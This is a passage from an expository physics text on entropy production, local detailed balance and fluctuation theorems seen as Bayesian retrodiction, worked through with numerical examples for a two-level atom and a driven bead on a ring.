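Now start from the final distribution pₙ and apply the same rule to the states in the opposite order. The reversed path has probability

P_R = pₙ(xₙ) r(xₙ₋₁|xₙ) … r(x₀|x₁).

If an experimenter changes the forces during the run, the reversed run uses those changes in reverse order. The mean *entropy production* is k times the relative entropy between the two:

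Σ = k ⟨ln(P_F/P_R)⟩, averaged over the forward paths.

Like any relative entropy, it can't be negative, whatever the physics. Taking the logarithm apart gives

Σ = k ⟨ln p₀(x₀) − ln pₙ(xₙ)⟩ + k ⟨sum over the steps of ln[r(y|x)/r(x|y)]⟩,

where each step goes from x to y. The first average is the change in the system's own Gibbs entropy. The second measures how lopsided the steps are.

For the atom's first step from equal probabilities, there are only four paths:

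| Path | Probability forwards | Probability of its reversal | k ln of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays low | 0.45 | 0.54 | −0.18k |
| Rises | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.88k |
| Drops | 0.15 | 0.06 | +0.92k |
| Stays high | 0.35 | 0.28 | +0.22k |

The average is +0.090k, which equals the fall in relative entropy to equilibrium, from 0.144k to 0.054k. The value is negative in half of the runs, but the average over all runs can't be negative. The third column adds up to 1, so the average of P_R/P_F over the forward runs is 1. This equality is another form of the fluctuation theorem. It is also pure mathematics, and the inequality follows from it.

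The ring's steady state is uniform, so the entropy terms cancel and only the term from the lopsided step probabilities remains. Σ therefore grows by (0.6 − 0.2)k ln 3 = 0.44k per step for as long as the force acts. In the general case, Pachter and colleagues split total irreversibility into the fall in relative entropy to the steady state and a second term. The second term is also never negative, and it is zero only when each step and its reversal are equally frequent in the steady state.

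### Why the ratio is heat

So far Σ is a property of probabilities. To make it the entropy of thermodynamics, we need to know that, for each step,

k ln[r(y|x)/r(x|y)] = (heat given to the surroundings)/T.

This premise is *local detailed balance*, and the atom satisfies it. A drop releases ε, so the right side is ε/T = k ln 3, and the left side is k ln(0.3/0.1), which is also k ln 3.

Counting microstates shows why a high-energy atom touching a heat reservoir is more likely to drop than a low-energy one is to rise. Suppose the reservoir has 1,000 microstates when the atom is high. If the atom drops, the reservoir gains energy ε and its entropy rises by ε/T, so its number of microstates grows by a factor of exp(ε/kT), here 3, to 3,000. Suppose also that in one step the laws of motion carry 300 of the 1,000 joint microstates with the atom high into ones with the atom low. With all velocities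 reversed, these 300 retrace their paths, and no other microstates with the atom low at that total energy lead back to high. If the reservoir's microstates are equally likely at the start of each step, a high atom drops with probability 300/1,000 = 0.3, and a low one rises with probability 300/3,000 = 0.1.

Ehrich, Esposito and colleagues (2019), in *Micro-reversibility and thermalization with collisional baths*, give the general derivation. Write x for the state of the system and w for that of the reservoir, and leave velocities aside. Time-reversal symmetry and Liouville's theorem together make the joint move from (x, w) to (y, w′) exactly as probable as its reversal. The probability of going from x to y is the sum of the joint moves, each weighted by the reservoir's canonical probability for w. The reverse move has the weight for w′ instead. Since total energy is conserved, the two weights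 differ by the same factor in every term, which gives

r(y|x)/r(x|y) = exp[(E_x − E_y)/kT].

The derivation assumes symmetry under time reversal, Liouville's theorem, conservation of energy, and a reservoir that starts every step in fresh equilibrium. Ehrich and colleagues compare the last assumption with Boltzmann's assumption about colliding molecules, because it ignores the possibility that a molecule that has already met the system will return. The reservoir assumption is also asymmetric in time. If the reservoir were instead in equilibrium and unrelated to the system at the *end* of every step, the same algebra would reverse the ratio, and heat would flow the wrong way.

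The choice of variables is also a physical matter. In a one-dimensional gas, fast particles reach a given spot more often than slow ones, so those that strike a fixed target have an average energy of kT, twice the average in the gas. The target therefore seems to be in contact with a bath out of equilibrium. Ehrich and colleagues showed that this appearance comes from leaving out the particles' positions. Liouville's theorem holds only for positions and momenta together, and including both restores the ratio.

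They also wrote down collision rules that look reasonable but don't preserve volume in phase space. A system with these rules doesn't settle at the temperature of its bath, and it violates the second law. Both inequalities for relative entropy would still hold, but they would no longer constrain heat divided by temperature, so neither would imply Clausius's law.

Where local detailed balance does hold, the two parts combine into

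change in the system's Gibbs entropy + (heat given to the surroundings)/T ≥ 0,

which applies to a single atom over a few steps and doesn't require it to start or finish in equilibrium. If there are several reservoirs, each step uses the temperature of the one involved, which is why the condition is "local". *Local Detailed Balance* (2014) extends it to reservoirs that also exchange volume and particles. The logarithm of the ratio is then the change in the reservoir's entropy, divided by k.

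The condition can fail in real systems. According to *Response theory* (2020), it fails if the bath is out of equilibrium or the coupling to it is too strong. *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026) points out that speaking of heat and entropy flux assumes the corresponding physics. Pachter and colleagues prefer to call Σ "irreversibility" rather than "entropy production", because many results about it hold even when its link with heat fails.

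In *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, Sagawa (2026) calculated the entropy production of text for GPT-2, a language model that produces one piece of a word at a time. When he reversed the order of whole sentences, the value tended to be larger for passages with a causal order than for passages without one. This entropy production measures how differently a passage reads backwards, not the heat from the computer.

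Even when the condition holds, it fixes only the ratio of the atom's two probabilities, and Maes (2020), in *Local detailed balance*, calls it at most "only half of the story". Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 have the same ratio as 0.3 and 0.1, but an atom with the smaller pair would take roughly ten times as long to cool.

### Reversal as retrodiction

A person who looks for inference in this derivation might find it in the reversed process. No experimenter needs to carry it out to define P_R, and for some processes it is hard to say what it would be. Buscemi and Scarani (2020), in *Fluctuation theorems from Bayesian retrodiction*, proposed that it is simply Bayes's rule applied to the original process. They took the stationary distribution π as the prior for the earlier state. The probability of having come from x, given that the system is now at y, is then

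r̂(x|y) = π(x) r(y|x)/π(y).

As with the urns, this gives the same numbers as the forward rule. An atom now in the lower state has a probability of 0.25 × 0.3/0.75 = 0.1 of having been in the upper state one step ago, and the same probability of rising in the next step.

If π is the canonical distribution, the formula gives

r(y|x)/r̂(x|y) = π(y)/π(x) = exp[(E_x − E_y)/kT],

the same ratio that mechanics gave. From this Buscemi and Scarani recovered several well-known results, including one that Gavin Crooks published in 1998. Suppose a system starts in equilibrium with energies E, and someone shifts the energies to E′, doing work W = E′_x − E_x if the state is x. The system then relaxes at temperature T. Take the new canonical distribution both as π and as the starting distribution for the reversal. The factors for the final state cancel, leaving

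P_F/P_R = exp[(F − E_x)/kT] / exp[(F′ − E′_x)/kT] = exp[(W − ΔF)/kT],

where F and F′ are the free energies before and after, and ΔF is their difference. So a run that takes 5kT more work than the free energy accounts for is exp(5), or 148, times as probable as its reversal. Crooks had assumed detailed balance for the relaxation. Buscemi and Scarani assumed only that it leaves the canonical distribution unchanged.

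That makes the method more general. It also gives a well-defined reversal where intuition fails, such as for some quantum processes where other definitions had produced probabilities that don't add up to 1.

In a follow-up, *Fluctuation Theorems with Retrodiction rather than Reverse Processes*, Aw, Buscemi and Scarani (2021) dropped the reversed process. They hold that only one process occurs, and that irreversibility is the mismatch between predicting it and retrodicting it. They took the idea from Satosi Watanabe, who had proposed decades earlier to replace irreversibility with "irretrodictability". They also proved that the ratio P_R/P_F splits into a factor for the initial state and a factor for the final state only if the reversal has the form of Bayes's rule. So the reversal must follow Bayes's rule whenever one can calculate the entropy production from the two end states separately.

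Retrodiction needs a prior, as the authors acknowledge. They proved that the answer is independent of the prior only for permutations, in which each state leads to exactly one other and no two lead to the same one. Exact mechanics is of this kind, but it produces no entropy. At the other extreme, when a process erases its input, retrodiction returns the prior. *Multi-Time States in Quantum and Operational Probabilistic Theories* (2026) finds the same in "boxworld", an invented theory with stronger correlations than quantum mechanics allows.

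The choice of prior determines whether the result has anything to do with heat. Aw and colleagues considered a uniform prior, which on one natural measure keeps prediction and retrodiction as close as possible on average. With this prior, retrodiction is perfect for the atom that starts with equal probabilities. P_R equals P_F on all four paths, so the calculated entropy production is zero. But the atom gives off heat on average, 0.1ε in the first step, and total entropy rises by 0.090k.

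A Bayesian observer who uses her actual starting distribution as the prior, and her actual prediction for the final state, finds no irreversibility in any process. To get the right answer for the atom, she has to retrodict as if it had started in equilibrium, even when she knows that it didn't. The reason for that choice is physical, since the equilibrium prior depends on the atom's energies and the temperature.

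Sagawa distinguishes in general between the true Bayesian retrodiction and the physically reversed process, and entropy production measures the gap between them. For an atom found in the lower state after one step, the true retrodiction gives a 25 percent chance that it began in the upper state, while the reversed process gives 10 percent. For an atom found in the upper state, the figures are 87.5 and 70 percent. Averaging the relative entropies of these pairs gives 0.090 again. Sagawa's everyday example is a child who doesn't study and whose mother then gets angry. One can infer from her anger that the child didn't study, but it would be odd to predict from it that the child won't study.

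Retrodiction with the stationary prior also leaves out the heat released in maintaining a steady state, though it does capture the approach to one. For the bead on the ring, π is uniform, so a bead now at one place came from the place behind it with probability 0.6. The retrodicted paths have the same probabilities as the forward ones, which makes the calculated entropy production zero, but the force produces 0.44k of entropy per step.

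Buscemi and Scarani also treated a system and a reservoir that together obey exact mechanics, and recovered the factor exp(ΔS/k), where ΔS is the entropy the reservoir gains. They gave the reservoir a canonical distribution at the start and another at the end. Under exact mechanics, the reservoir's final distribution wouldn't be canonical, because it would carry traces of contact with the system. Replacing it with a canonical one is the step Jaynes took for the expanded gas, applied here to the reservoir. They acknowledge that the resulting reversal is partial, not the complete Bayesian reverse.

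Aw and colleagues doubt that any experiment will decide between the two accounts. Experiments that stretched and refolded single RNA molecules confirmed Crooks's relation, but both accounts fit the result. Aw and colleagues prefer retrodiction for its economy. *Quantum measurement retrodiction and entropic uncertainty relations* (2025) is more cautious about what the mathematics means. It calls retrodictive arguments in quantum theory "conceptually delicate", adopts them only as a working hypothesis, and distinguishes the order of inference from the order of events in time.
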